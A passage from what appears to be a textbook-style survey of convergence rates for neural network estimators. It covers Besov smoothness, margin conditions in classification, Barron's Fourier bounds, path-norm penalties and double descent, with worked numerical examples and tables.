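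Suppose a function on [0,1] is 0 up to some point and 1 after it. Its values at x and x + h differ by 1 for x in an interval of length h, and are equal for all other x. The average of the p-th power of this difference is h, and the p-th root of that average is h^(1/p). The function's smoothness in this averaged sense is the exponent 1/p, which is 1 for p = 1 and 1/2 for p = 2. It has no Hölder smoothness, because the largest difference is 1 however small h is.

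Taiji Suzuki showed in 2019 that, for functions of one variable with p < 2, networks attain the rate n^(−2β/(2β+1)) up to logarithmic factors, where β is now the Besov smoothness. A network can use most of its linear pieces where the function is rough, so the approximation error falls as fast as for evenly smooth functions. According to the survey of rates in *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning* (Hayakawa and Suzuki, 2019), this rate is minimax up to logarithmic factors.

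Many classical methods are slower on these classes. An estimator is linear if its prediction at x is a weighted sum of the responses,

f̂(x) = Σᵢ Yᵢ wᵢ(x),

where the weights wᵢ(x) depend on the inputs but not on the responses. Regressograms with fixed cells, kernel averages and kernel ridge regression are all linear. In one dimension, Hayakawa and Suzuki report that no linear estimator beats n^(−2β′/(2β′+1)), where

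β′ = β + 1/2 − 1/p.

With β = p = 1, the rate exponent is 2/3 for networks and at best 1/2 for linear estimators. At n = 1,000,000 observations, n^(-2/3) is 0.0001 and n^(-1/2) is 0.001. The difference is smaller for smoother targets. With β = 2 and p = 1, the exponent is 0.8 for networks and at best 0.75 for linear estimators.

A regressogram with cells of width h blurs the jump across a whole cell, which adds a squared error of order h. The variance is of order 1/(nh), so the sum is smallest at h = n^(−1/2), where it is of order n^(−1/2). Narrow cells are needed only at the jump, but a linear method cannot use the responses to locate it. A method that uses them can locate the jump to within about 1/n and average all the points on either side, for a risk of order 1/n. A ReLU network can do this by approximating the jump with a steep ramp. For piecewise constant functions, Hayakawa and Suzuki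 proved that networks reach 1/n up to logarithms and that no linear estimator converges faster than n^(−1/2).

Their explanation is that linear estimators cannot distinguish a class from its convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of its members. To see why, substitute Yᵢ = f₀(Xᵢ) + ξᵢ into the formula for f̂. The error is then

[Σᵢ f₀(Xᵢ) wᵢ(x) − f₀(x)] + Σᵢ ξᵢ wᵢ(x).

The noise part is the same for every target. The part in brackets is linear in f₀, so its mean square is a convex function of f₀. The risk at an average of several targets is therefore at most the highest risk among those targets, so a linear estimator has the same worst-case risk on the hull as on the class. The hull can be much larger than the class. For example, averages of single jumps include every function that rises from 0 to 1 without falling, and no estimator can achieve a rate faster than n^(−2/3) over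 all of those functions.

Additive functions with a given smoothness form a convex class, so restricting to linear estimators, such as the additive splines above, does not slow the rate. Functions of the form g(w·x), with an unknown direction w, do not form a convex class, because an average of two such functions generally varies in two directions.

Hayakawa and Suzuki also study infinite sums of shifted and rescaled copies of a few basic shapes, in which only a few coefficients are large. The advantage of networks over linear methods grows as the coefficients become sparser. For some of these classes, the best rate for linear methods is arbitrarily slow, but Hayakawa and Suzuki have no upper bound for networks on those classes. Their positive results assume sparse networks, normal noise, uniformly distributed inputs and exact minimization of the training loss.

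Wavelet thresholding is also nonlinear. It estimates every coefficient and keeps only those that stand out from the noise, so it adds detail where the responses support it. David Donoho and Iain Johnstone showed in the 1990s that it attains the Besov rate, so networks only match the best older methods on these one-dimensional classes.

### Classification with few ambiguous labels

In binary classification, we predict a label Y that is either 1 or −1. Let η(x) be the probability that Y = 1 given X = x. The best classifier predicts 1 where η(x) > 1/2 and −1 elsewhere. The excess risk is the probability of misclassification minus that of the best classifier, so the rates below are not for squared error. Choosing a different label from the best classifier at x increases the probability of error there by |2η(x) − 1|, which is small when η(x) is near 1/2 and close to 1 when η(x) is near 0 or 1.

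The margin exponent q describes how rare the ambiguous inputs are. It is a number for which

P(|2η(X) − 1| < s) ≤ C · s^q for every s > 0.

The condition imposes no restriction when q = 0. If X is uniform on [0,1] and η(x) = x, then q = 1. When q = ∞, no inputs have η(x) close to 1/2. Terminology varies between papers. *Fast convergence rates of deep neural networks for classification* (Kim, Ohn and Kim, 2018) calls q the noise exponent and uses "margin exponent" for a condition on distances.

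They fit sparse ReLU networks with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − Y·f(X)), whose best predictor is the best classifier itself. The margin condition changes both terms of the balance. The estimation term becomes

(V/n)^((q+1)/(q+2)),

which is the slow √(V/n) at q = 0 and approaches V/n as q grows. The reason is similar to the one for squared loss. When ambiguous inputs are rare, a classifier with little excess risk must agree with the best one at most inputs, so noise has little chance to make it look better than it is.

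To see the effect on the approximation term, suppose that η has smoothness β and that a network approximates it to within δ. The network chooses the wrong label only where |2η − 1| is at most 2δ. The probability of such an input is at most of order δ^q, and each mistake adds at most 2δ to the risk. The approximation term is therefore of order δ^(q+1), with δ = V^(−β/d). Setting the two terms equal gives V = n^(d/(β(q+2)+d)) and a rate of

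n^(−β(q+1)/(β(q+2)+d)).

Kim and colleagues proved this rate with n replaced by n/(log n)³. Jean-Yves Audibert and Alexandre Tsybakov showed in 2007 that no classifier can achieve a faster rate than the one without logarithms.

We can also assume that the boundary between the two predicted labels is smooth, while η itself may be rough or even jump there. A boundary in d dimensions is locally the graph of a function of d − 1 variables, and a network of capacity V can approximate it to within about V^(−β/(d−1)), where β is now the smoothness of the boundary. With the same estimation term, the rate is

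n^(−β(q+1)/(β(q+2)+(d−1)(q+1))),

again up to logarithms. The table gives the exponents for β = 2.

| Margin exponent q | Smooth η, d = 4 | Smooth η, d = 100 | Smooth boundary, d = 4 | Smooth boundary, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| ∞ | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

When only the boundary is smooth, clear labels hardly help in high dimension, because many inputs may still lie close to the boundary and we have to determine which side each is on. Kim and colleagues' rate for this case is also slower than Tsybakov's lower bound, although the difference shrinks as q grows. They did not know whether the hinge loss caused the difference. *Minimax Optimal Deep Neural Network Classifiers Under Smooth Decision Boundary* (2022) removes it under a local version of the margin condition by fitting separate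 networks in different regions and combining them.

A third condition requires that few inputs lie near the boundary. If the probability of an input within a distance s of the boundary is at most of order s^k, then misplacing the boundary by V^(−β/(d−1)) adds only a term of order V^(−kβ/(d−1)) to the risk. This replaces d − 1 by (d − 1)/k in the rate. For β = 2, d = 100 and q = ∞, the exponent rises from 0.02 at k = 1 to 0.17 at k = 10 and 0.67 at k = 100. As k goes to infinity, the rate approaches n^(−(q+1)/(q+2)), which depends on neither the dimension nor the smoothness.

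Most practitioners use the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss. Minimizing it estimates the log-odds, which is more than classification requires, and Kim and colleagues expect it to converge more slowly in general. But they proved that it reaches the same rate as the hinge loss at q = ∞, up to logarithmic factors, if inputs are rare near the boundary and nearly all labels are almost certain. In their experiments on pairs of similar image categories, the two losses performed about equally. With 5,000 training images each of cats and dogs, the average accuracy was 87.6% for the hinge loss and 87.9% for the logistic loss.

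### The hard margin

The case q = ∞, called the hard margin, means that |2η(X) − 1| is always above some δ > 0. With δ = 0.2, for example, the more likely label always has a probability above 0.6.

A hard margin lets us use the regression bounds directly. If we fit a network f̂ to the ±1 labels with squared loss, it estimates 2η − 1. Wherever f̂ has the wrong sign, it is off by at least |2η − 1|, so the excess misclassification risk is at most

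(1/δ) · E(f̂(X) − (2η(X) − 1))².

This gives the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)), which is always slower than n^(−1). But the inequality is loose because it includes errors too small to change the predicted label.

Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025) proved in *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers* that the exponent can exceed 1 and grow without limit as η becomes smoother. They fit the network with squared loss and a penalty on the size of its weights. Once the network class can approximate 2η − 1 closely enough, the fitted network can get the sign wrong only if its weights are far from the best ones. The probability of this falls exponentially in n for a fixed network size, and the proof lets the network grow slowly enough that the exponential decay outweighs the effect of the growth. The remaining error is mostly approximation error, which falls quickly for very smooth functions.

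For tanh and sigmoid activations, ordinary smoothness of η is enough. For ReLU and most other common activations, Tepakbong and colleagues need a further assumption that ties η to the distribution of the inputs, so that networks whose depth grows more slowly than the smoothness can still approximate η well. They call this assumption highly non-standard, give four examples where it holds, and show that their hard-margin rate is essentially optimal under it. All the results also assume that the weights of the smallest exact solutions stay bounded as n grows.

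The theorem is of little use at moderate smoothness. With the tanh activation, a squared penalty on the weights and d = 4, the exponent is at most β/(92r²), where r > 1 measures how flat the expected loss is near its minimum. An exponent above 1 would require more than 92 derivatives. At β = 2, the exponent is at most about 0.02, while the regression bound gives 0.5.

Fast rates under a hard margin are also not specific to networks. A continuous η must pass through the forbidden values around 1/2 to get from one class to the other, so an empty gap must separate the two classes. If 2η − 1 is Lipschitz with constant 1 and δ = 0.2, the gap is at least 0.4 wide, and no cell of side 0.25 can contain inputs from both sides. We can then classify by a majority vote in each cell. By Hoeffding's inequality, a vote among m labels is wrong with probability at most exp(−m · 0.2²/2), which is 0.14 for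 100 labels and 2 × 10^(−9) for 1,000. In four dimensions there are 256 cells, so a few hundred thousand observations could be enough. The error falls exponentially because the number of cells does not have to grow with n. Tepakbong and colleagues note that such rates were already known for local polynomials and kernel methods, and that theirs is the first result of this kind for conventional deep networks.

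### Checking the assumptions

We cannot verify from a finite sample that the target is smooth, because noise hides sufficiently small bumps. We also cannot verify that it is a composition of simpler functions. If an additive model has clearly higher validation error than a general network, the target is probably not additive, but it may still be a composition of some other kind, and there are too many possible structures to test one by one. The intrinsic dimension of the inputs is easier to study, since we can estimate it from the distances between neighbouring data points.

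Kim and colleagues looked for evidence of a margin in the cat and dog images of CIFAR-10, a standard data set of small photographs. They blended randomly paired cat and dog images in varying proportions. The blends that were 30% to 70% dog did not look like real photographs, which they took as a sign that few real images lie near the boundary. They also found that a trained network assigned most test images probabilities close to 0 or 1.

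Neither check is strong. Five blended pairs show that the straight line from a cat to a dog leaves the set of real images, but the boundary may come close to real images in other directions. Tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image often change the label a trained network assigns. The probabilities also come from the network, and trained networks are often overconfident. A better test of the margin condition would be to ask many people to label the same images and count how often they disagree.

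We do not need to know which assumption holds to benefit from it, because validation can choose the network size, as it does when β is unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest the same approach for classification. They say they know of no other estimator with fast rates under all three of their conditions, although the best network size differs between conditions. Under any single assumption, some older method usually does as well, but we would have to know which method to choose.

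The assumptions also do not have to hold exactly. If f₀ is within root-mean-square distance ρ of a function with the assumed structure, the oracle inequality adds only a constant times ρ² to the bound. In the additive example, the bound at a million observations was about 0.0004, so a departure from additivity of 0.02 would roughly double it. With a hundred times more data, the bound for an exactly additive target would be about 0.00001, and the same departure would account for nearly all of an additive model's error. A general network could learn the rest of the target, but only at the slower rate for ten variables.

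## One-hidden-layer networks and smoothness measured by the Fourier transform

The earliest explicit rates for neural networks depend on an assumption about the frequencies in the target function. Halbert White showed in 1990 that the risk of a fitted network goes to zero as the network and the sample grow, but did not show how fast. Andrew Barron derived the rate in two papers. The first bounds the approximation error of networks with one hidden layer, and the second adds an estimation term and balances the two.

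### Barron's constant

The Fourier transform writes a function as a sum of waves,

f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) f̂(ω) dω,

where ω is a list of d frequencies and |f̂(ω)| is the size of the wave with those frequencies. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, measures smoothness by weighting the size of each wave by its frequency:

C = ∫ |ω| · |f̂(ω)| dω.

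Here |ω| is the sum of the absolute values of the d frequencies, and the inputs lie in the cube [−1, 1]^d. On the unit cube, C is half as large. For example, 0.5·cos(3x₁ + x₂) has C = 0.5 × 4 = 2 on [−1, 1]^d. Only the values of f on the cube matter, so we may extend f outside the cube in whatever way makes C smallest.

Barron's theorem concerns sigmoidal units, whose output rises from one fixed level to another, as a step or a logistic curve does. For every N, some network with N such units in one hidden layer has a mean squared error of at most C²/N, whatever the distribution of the inputs. The difference of two ReLU units can form a ramp between two fixed levels, which is a sigmoidal unit, so a ReLU network needs at most 2N units to achieve the same bound.

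### Averaging randomly chosen units

The proof picks the units at random. Apart from a constant, f is an average of waves of the form

(C/|ω|) · cos(ω·x + θ),

where we draw ω with probability proportional to |ω| · |f̂(ω)|, and θ is the phase of the wave. Each wave depends on x only through z = ω·x/|ω|, which lies between −1 and 1, and its slope in z is at most C. It therefore rises and falls by at most 2C in total, and we can build it, again up to a constant, by averaging steps that jump between −C and C. So f itself is a constant plus an average of such steps.

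If we draw N of these steps independently and average them, the result has the right mean and a variance of at most C²/N at every x. The expected squared error is therefore at most C²/N, so at least one choice of N steps has an error no larger than that. The average of those steps is a network with N units. A smooth sigmoid can approximate a step when its weights are large.

The dimension does not affect the rate because the variance of an average depends on the number of draws, not on the number of steps available. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll hardly depends on the size of the country. Barron credits this lemma about averages to Bernard Maurey.

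### The limit for fixed functions

Older methods such as polynomials, splines and Fourier series also use a weighted sum of N functions, but these functions are fixed in advance and only their coefficients depend on the target. Barron proved that for any fixed choice of N functions, the worst squared error over targets with a given C is at least of order N^(−2/d).

The proof compares the N fixed functions with 2N mutually orthogonal waves. Linear combinations of the N functions form a space of dimension at most N, which can capture, on average, at most half of a wave's squared length. So for some wave, even the best combination misses at least half of the squared length. When the input dimension is high, there are enough low-frequency waves to choose all 2N from them, and a low-frequency wave can have a large amplitude without exceeding the limit on C.

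With d = 10 and N = 10,000, there are more than 20,000 waves whose frequencies are whole multiples of π adding up to at most 8π. Barron's argument then gives a squared error of at least 0.0004·C² for any 10,000 fixed functions, while a network with 10,000 units is guaranteed an error of at most 0.0001·C². With 100,000 functions or units, the lower bound for fixed functions is 0.0002·C² and the guarantee for networks is 0.00001·C². The network can do better because its inner weights can be adjusted to produce waves or steps that suit the target.

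### Barron's risk bound

Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, fits these networks to n observations. He assumes that Y stays within a known interval, clips the network's output to that interval, and restricts the weights to a fine grid. A network with N units has N(d + 2) + 1 parameters, and each takes a number of digits proportional to log n, so the capacity is of order Nd log n. The excess risk is at most of order

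C²/N + (Nd/n) log n.

The two terms are equal at

N = C · (n/(d log n))^(1/2),

which gives a risk of order C · ((d/n) log n)^(1/2).

With C = 2, d = 10, a million observations and constants ignored, log n is 13.8, the best N is about 170, and each term is about 0.024. Doubling N to 340 would lower the approximation term to 0.012 and raise the estimation term to 0.047. If C stays at 2 while d rises to 100, the best N falls to 54 and each term rises to 0.074. For Hölder targets with β = 2, the same change in dimension raises each term from 0.019 to 0.59.

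### Choosing N without knowing C

The best N depends on C, which we do not know. Barron's solution is to charge each candidate network for the length of its description. Every network f on the grid, of every size, gets a code length ℓ(f), and the lengths must satisfy

Σ e^(−ℓ(f)) ≤ 1.

This is the condition for an unambiguous code, with lengths in units of 1/log 2 ≈ 1.44 bits. We can also read e^(−ℓ(f)) as a prior probability. The estimator minimizes

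training loss + λℓ(f)/n.

If Y lies in an interval of length b and λ > 5b²/3, the risk is at most a constant times the smallest value of

E(f(X) − f₀(X))² + λℓ(f)/n

over all candidates. The constant is 7 for λ = 2b² and 2.5 for λ = 3b², far below the 3,600 in Ou and Bölcskei's inequality, though Barron assumes bounded Y.

The candidates include good networks of the size we would have chosen if we knew C. Their code length is of order Nd log n, plus about 2 log(1 + N) to encode the size and a similar amount to encode a bound on the output weights. These additions are negligible, so the estimator reaches the order C · ((d/n) log n)^(1/2) without knowing C. For d = 10, n = 10^6, b = 2 and λ = 8, and with a length of log n per parameter, each extra unit increases the penalty by 12 × 13.8 × 8/10^6 ≈ 0.0013, so the method adds a unit only if doing so lowers the training loss by more than this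 amount.

McCaffrey and Gallant soon showed that the weights need not lie on a grid, at least when we know a bound on C.

### Fitting one unit at a time

These theorems assume that we can find the best network, which requires searching over all its weights at once. Lee Jones showed that it is enough to add one unit at a time. At each step, we mix the current network with one new unit, choosing the unit and the proportions to make the error as small as possible, and leave the inner weights of the earlier units alone. If the squared error before a step is e and the error after it is e′, then

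1/e′ ≥ 1/e + 1/C².

After N steps, 1/e is at least N/C², so the error is again at most C²/N.

Each step still requires a search over the inner weights of one unit, and the error can have many local minima. Klusowski and Barron (2016), in *Risk Bounds for High-dimensional Ridge Function Combinations Including Neural Networks*, show that the new unit's correlation with the remaining error only has to be within a constant factor of the highest possible. Fitting one unit at a time replaces one search over about Nd weights with N searches over d weights each. Barron wrote in 1993 that no known algorithm provably gave an accurate result in time polynomial in d, so his theorem removed the curse of dimensionality from the accuracy but not from the computation.

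### How C depends on the dimension

The exponent 1/2 holds in every dimension, but C can grow exponentially with d. Suppose that f is a product g(x₁) · g(x₂) · … · g(x_d), where the sizes of the waves in g add up to a, and to c when we weight them by frequency. The formula for C then gives

C = d · c · a^(d−1).

If a = 1.5, the last factor is about 38 at d = 10 and 3 × 10^17 at d = 100. The sample size required for a given risk grows like C²d, so no data set would be large enough at d = 100. Barron suggests that deeper networks may handle some of these targets better, and Schmidt-Hieber's results on composition confirm this for products of smooth one-variable functions.

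Even moderate growth of C with d can make Barron's bound large. The bell curve exp(−|x|²/2), where |x| is the ordinary length of x, is a product with a = 1, and its C is 0.8·d. At d = 10 and n = 10^6, C is 8 and the two terms of Barron's bound add up to 0.19. But predicting the constant 0.21 everywhere has an excess risk of just 0.01 when the inputs are evenly spread, because in ten dimensions the bell curve is nearly flat over most of the cube. Ignoring constants, Barron's bound falls below 0.01 only after about 500 million observations.

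A function with a large C can still be easy for networks. The majority function on d binary inputs outputs 1 if at least half of them are 1. A single step unit computes it exactly, even though the sum of the sizes of the function's Fourier waves grows faster than any fixed power of d.

The condition that C is finite also becomes more demanding as d grows. Barron shows that C is finite if f has continuous partial derivatives up to order d/2 + 2, with d/2 rounded down. That is 7 derivatives at d = 10 and 52 at d = 100. For functions this smooth, the ordinary theory gives a rate at least as good, since Stone's exponent for β = 7 and d = 10 is 14/24 ≈ 0.58. Barron's class extends the fast rate to functions that have fewer derivatives but are rough in only a few directions. For example, a function g(w·x) of one weighted sum has a C that depends only on g and the size of the weights, and g needs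 little more than one derivative for C to be finite.

Faster approximation requires still more smoothness. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2026) describes one-hidden-layer ReLU networks whose squared error falls like N^(−4), up to logarithms, but this rate requires a smoothness of 2(d + 1) in the Fourier sense, which is 22 at d = 10.

### Lower bounds, and more inputs than observations

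For targets built from waves, no estimator can improve much on the exponent 1/2 when d is large. Klusowski and Barron (2017), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Ridge Combinations Including Neural Nets*, consider sums of sine waves whose coefficients add up to at most v₁ in absolute value and whose frequencies, in multiples of π, add up to at most v₀. With standard normal noise and evenly spread inputs, the worst-case risk of every estimator is at least of order

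v₁ · (d log(1 + v₀/d)/n)^(1/2)

if v₀ exceeds d and d is large compared with log n. The same bound holds for averages of steps that are large enough to contain these waves.

The proof uses combinations of the same number of waves, chosen so that any two combinations differ in many waves, and applies Fano's inequality as in the proof with bumps. It determines the exponent of n in this range but not the dependence on the dimension. C can be as large as about 4.4·v₀v₁ for these waves, so Barron's upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order v₀, ignoring logarithmic factors.

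Barron's bound is uninformative when d exceeds n. For the genomic data set with 801 samples and 20,531 variables, ((d/n) log n)^(1/2) is about 13. Klusowski and Barron replace d by log d, but their bound has a smaller exponent. If the absolute values of each unit's inner weights sum to at most v₀, we can apply the sampling argument to the weights themselves. We draw a few input variables at random, with probabilities proportional to the size of their weights, and average them. About (v₀/ε)² draws give the weighted sum to within ε, and naming each variable takes about log d units of information. Describing a unit's weights therefore takes on the order of (v₀/ε)² log d units instead of d log(v₀/ε).

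For activations with a Lipschitz slope, the resulting risk is of order ((log d)/n)^(1/3), or ((log d)/n)^(2/5) if the weights lie on a suitable grid. These rates omit factors for the size of the weights and the noise. For the genomic data, the two rates are about 0.23 and 0.17, and the lower bound for sine waves, which has exponent 1/2, is about 0.11.

### The minimax rate for Fourier classes

When d stays fixed and n grows, the exponent can be slightly above 1/2. For averages of steps, Yuhong Yang and Barron had shown by 1999 that the best exponent lies between

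1/2 + 1/(2(2d + 1)) and 1/2 + 1/(2(d + 1)),

which are 0.524 and 0.545 at d = 10. Functions with a bounded C form a smaller class than the averages of steps. According to *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* (2021), a list of 2^m functions covers the smaller class more finely by a factor of m^(1/(2d)). At d = 10 and m = 10^6, this factor is 2.

Ma and Yang (2026), in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, determined the rate for the Fourier classes in September 2026. They weight each wave by (1 + |ω|)^s, so s = 1 corresponds to Barron's condition, and consider targets for which the weighted sizes add up to at most 1. Deep ReLU networks learn every such target at the rate

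n^(−(d+2s)/(2d+2s))

up to logarithmic factors, and no estimator can have a better exponent.

The improvement over 1/2 comes from treating low and high frequencies differently. About R^d waves have whole-number frequencies up to R, so with N waves we can include all of those up to R = N^(1/d) and sample only the rest. The amplitudes of the rest add up to at most R^(−s) = N^(−s/d), and sampling reduces the error by a factor of √N, so the approximation error is of order N^(−1/2−s/d). A ReLU subnetwork of width 21 and depth of order (log n)² computes each wave accurately enough, so the capacity V is of order N up to logarithmic factors. Balancing the squared approximation error V^(−1−2s/d) with the estimation error V/n gives V = n^(d/(2d+2s)) and the rate above.

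For s = 1 the gain is small except in low dimension:

| Input dimension d | Exponent for s = 1 | Factor gained over n^(−1/2) at n = 10^6 | Hölder smoothness β with the same exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 32 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 1.9 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 1.07 | 51 |

At d = 10, the exponent is 12/22, and cutting the risk tenfold takes 68 times as much data instead of 100 times. s would have to equal d to raise the exponent to 0.75.

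The last column follows from Stone's formula, since substituting β = s + d/2 into 2β/(2β + d) gives (d + 2s)/(2d + 2s). Ma and Yang cite a result that explains the match. Every function whose smoothness, measured by averages of squares, is slightly above s + d/2 belongs to the Fourier class with index s. The class also contains much rougher functions, such as single waves of high frequency, but they do not worsen the exponent. So the rate avoids the curse of dimensionality only in the sense that the smoothness it corresponds to rises with d.

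The logarithms in Ma and Yang's upper bound outweigh the gain from its better exponent at any realistic sample size. For s = 1, d = 10 and normal noise, the bound contains a factor of (log n)^4.7, which is about 250,000 at a million observations, while the better exponent lowers the bound by a factor of only 1.9. If the constants were equal, the bound would fall below Barron's 1994 bound only at around n = 10^258.

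These logarithms probably come from the proof. *Approximation Rates of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) removes all logarithmic factors from the metric entropy of the Fourier classes, for the largest gap and for weaker average distances. With evenly spread inputs and normal noise, the equation κ² = H(κ)/n should therefore give the minimax rate without logarithms, but this does not show that ReLU networks attain that rate.

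## Networks with more parameters than data, and what gradient descent attains

Balancing approximation and estimation error always puts the best capacity below the number of observations, but many networks in use have far more parameters than observations. *Nonasymptotic Theory for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang and Lin, 2021) mentions AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images. For such a network V/n is above 50 and gives no guarantee, yet AlexNet predicted well on new images. *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (Yang and Zhou, 2023) concludes that the usual rates cannot fully explain why neural networks succeed in practice.

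V/n is so large because V depends on all the functions a network of that size can compute, including jagged ones that need large weights. If we limit the total size of the weights instead of their number, even a very wide network can belong to a small class.

### A budget for the weights

Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer of N units,

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

with inputs in the unit ball. Its path norm is

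Σᵢ |aᵢ| · |(wᵢ, bᵢ)|,

where |(wᵢ, bᵢ)| is the ordinary length of the list of incoming weights and bias. (Some papers add up the absolute values of the incoming weights instead, and Wang and Lin call the version above the scaled variation norm.)

A wide network need not have a large path norm. If we replace one unit with 1,000 copies, each with a thousandth of the output weight, neither the function nor the path norm changes. Bends in the function raise the norm. With one input, each unit changes the slope by |aᵢwᵢ| at one point, so the path norm is at least the total change in slope. The hat function from the squaring construction has a path norm of about 9. The sawtooth with 16 teeth changes slope by 64 at 31 points, so a network with one hidden layer needs a path norm of at least 1,984 to compute it.

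Let M be the largest path norm we allow. For β < (d+3)/2, a wide enough network within this budget approximates every function in the Hölder ball to within order

M^(−2β/(d+3−2β)).

Blurring the target over distances of order h explains this exponent. With suitable averaging weights, the blur changes the target by at most order h^β, and the kth-order derivatives of the blurred target are at most about h^(β−k). A function with about (d+3)/2 bounded derivatives has a bounded path norm, so the blurred target needs a path-norm budget M of order h^(β−(d+3)/2). Solving for h and substituting it into h^β gives the formula.

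A larger budget also makes the class larger. A refinement of Barron's sampling argument shows that any network with path norm M, however wide, is within ε of a network with only about (M/ε)^(2d/(d+3)) units. Up to a logarithm, this number is the capacity of the class at resolution ε. Setting it equal to nε² and solving for ε² gives an estimation term of order

M^(2d/(2d+3)) · n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)).

The capacity bound does not depend on the actual width N. It grows as a power of 1/ε with exponent below 2, so empirical risk minimization avoids the difficulty it has over the whole Hölder ball when β < d/2.

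The squared approximation error equals the estimation term when

M = n^((d+3−2β)/(2d+4β)),

and both are then n^(−2β/(2β+d)), which is Stone's rate. For β = 2, d = 4 and a million observations, ignoring constants, the best budget is about 13 and each term is 0.001. The network needs about 1,000 hidden units, but it may have any number above that. With a million units it has six million parameters and the same guarantee. It is safer to set the budget too high than too low. In this example, doubling M multiplies the estimation term by 1.7, while halving it multiplies the approximation term by 6.3.

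Yang and Zhou proved this rate, up to one factor of log n, for bounded Y and any distribution of the inputs on the ball. In an earlier paper, they used an estimation term of order M/√n, which gives the slower rate n^(−2β/(d+3+2β)), or 0.007 instead of 0.001 in the example. The improvement is similar to the earlier one from √(V/n) to V/n.

### Weight decay

In practice, people who want small weights usually add a penalty on the sum of squared weights, called weight decay, to the training loss. For networks with one hidden layer this amounts to penalizing the path norm. For each unit,

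|a| · |(w, b)| ≤ (a² + |(w, b)|²)/2,

with equality when |a| and |(w, b)| are equal. We can always make them equal by rescaling the unit, which leaves the function unchanged. For example, a unit with a = 8 and |(w, b)| = 2 contributes 16 to the path norm and 34 to half the sum of squares. Rescaling both to 4 reduces the 34 to 16. So minimizing the training loss plus λ/2 times the sum of squares produces the same functions as minimizing the training loss plus λ times the path norm.

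Yang and Zhou proved that this estimator has the same rate as the one with a fixed budget if λ is of order n^(−(d+3+2β)/(2d+4β)) · log n. This expression is about 0.001 in the running example. The right λ depends on β, as the right M does, so we would again choose it by validation.

### Saturation at high smoothness

If β exceeds (d+3)/2, a fixed bound on the path norm is enough for the whole Hölder ball, and the risk bound is of order n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)) · log n. The exponent is that of Stone's rate at β = (d+3)/2, and it does not improve for smoother targets. It is the best possible over the class of functions that infinitely wide networks with a bounded path norm can represent. That class resembles Barron's and includes functions much rougher than those in the Hölder ball at such high β.

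A smoother activation raises the limit. Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, study the activation σ(t)^s, which is the ReLU for s = 1 and max(t, 0)² for s = 2. They penalize a version of the path norm based on absolute values, and they allow any noise whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Their targets have bounded derivatives up to order β. For whole-number β below s + (d+1)/2, the fitted networks attain the minimax rate up to a factor of log n. From that point on, the exponent stays at

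(d+2s+1)/(2d+2s+1).

For d = 4 the exponents are:

| Activation | Smoothness limit | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 (ReLU) | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| s = 2 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| s = 3 | 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| s = 4 | 6.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Minimax rate | none | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The limit matters mostly in low dimension, since at d = 100 it is 51.5 even for the ReLU. It also applies to the bound and may not apply to the networks themselves. The proof treats a very smooth target like any other member of the larger path-norm class, and Li, Liu and Shi do not show that the fitted network converges as slowly as the bound.

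### Double descent

In many experiments, test error falls as the model grows, then rises, then falls again once the model has more parameters than it needs to fit every data point. Mikhail Belkin and coauthors named this pattern double descent in 2019.

Linear regression shows the effect most simply. Suppose f₀ is zero, the noise variance is 1, and we fit p independent standard normal features to 100 observations by least squares. If several solutions fit equally well, we take the one with the smallest coefficients. The expected excess risk is p/(99 − p) for p < 99 and 100/(p − 101) for p > 101. It is about 1 at p = 50, 98 at p = 98, about 11 at p = 110 and about 0.1 at p = 1,000. When p is close to 100, there is essentially one way to fit all the noise, and it usually requires huge coefficients. With 1,000 features, there are many ways to fit the noise, and the smallest solution spreads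 it over many small coefficients.

Wang and Lin derived a risk bound with this shape for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, fitted by minimizing the training loss plus a path-norm penalty. It holds for every width N. If S is the norm of the target and the noise is normal with variance γ², the excess risk is of order

S² · N^(−(d+3)/d) + (γ² + S²) · min(Nd(log n)/n, √(d(log n)/n)).

The estimation term grows with N until N is about √(n/(d log n)) and then stays constant, while the approximation term keeps falling. With d = 6, n = 1,000 and S = γ = 1, which are the settings of Wang and Lin's own illustration, and ignoring constants, the bound is:

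| Width N | Approximation | Estimation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Here the very wide network has a slightly lower bound than the best narrow one. With a million observations, the narrow network has the lower bound, at 0.011 for a width of 38 compared with 0.018 for very wide networks. A higher signal-to-noise ratio favours the wide network.

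The estimation term can stop growing because the penalty makes many units redundant. If two units are active on exactly the same training inputs and their output weights have the same sign, we can replace them with a single unit whose incoming weights are the sum of theirs, each scaled by its output weight. The predictions on the training data stay the same, and by the triangle inequality the path norm falls unless the two units were already parallel. At the minimum, all such units are therefore parallel and equivalent to a single unit.

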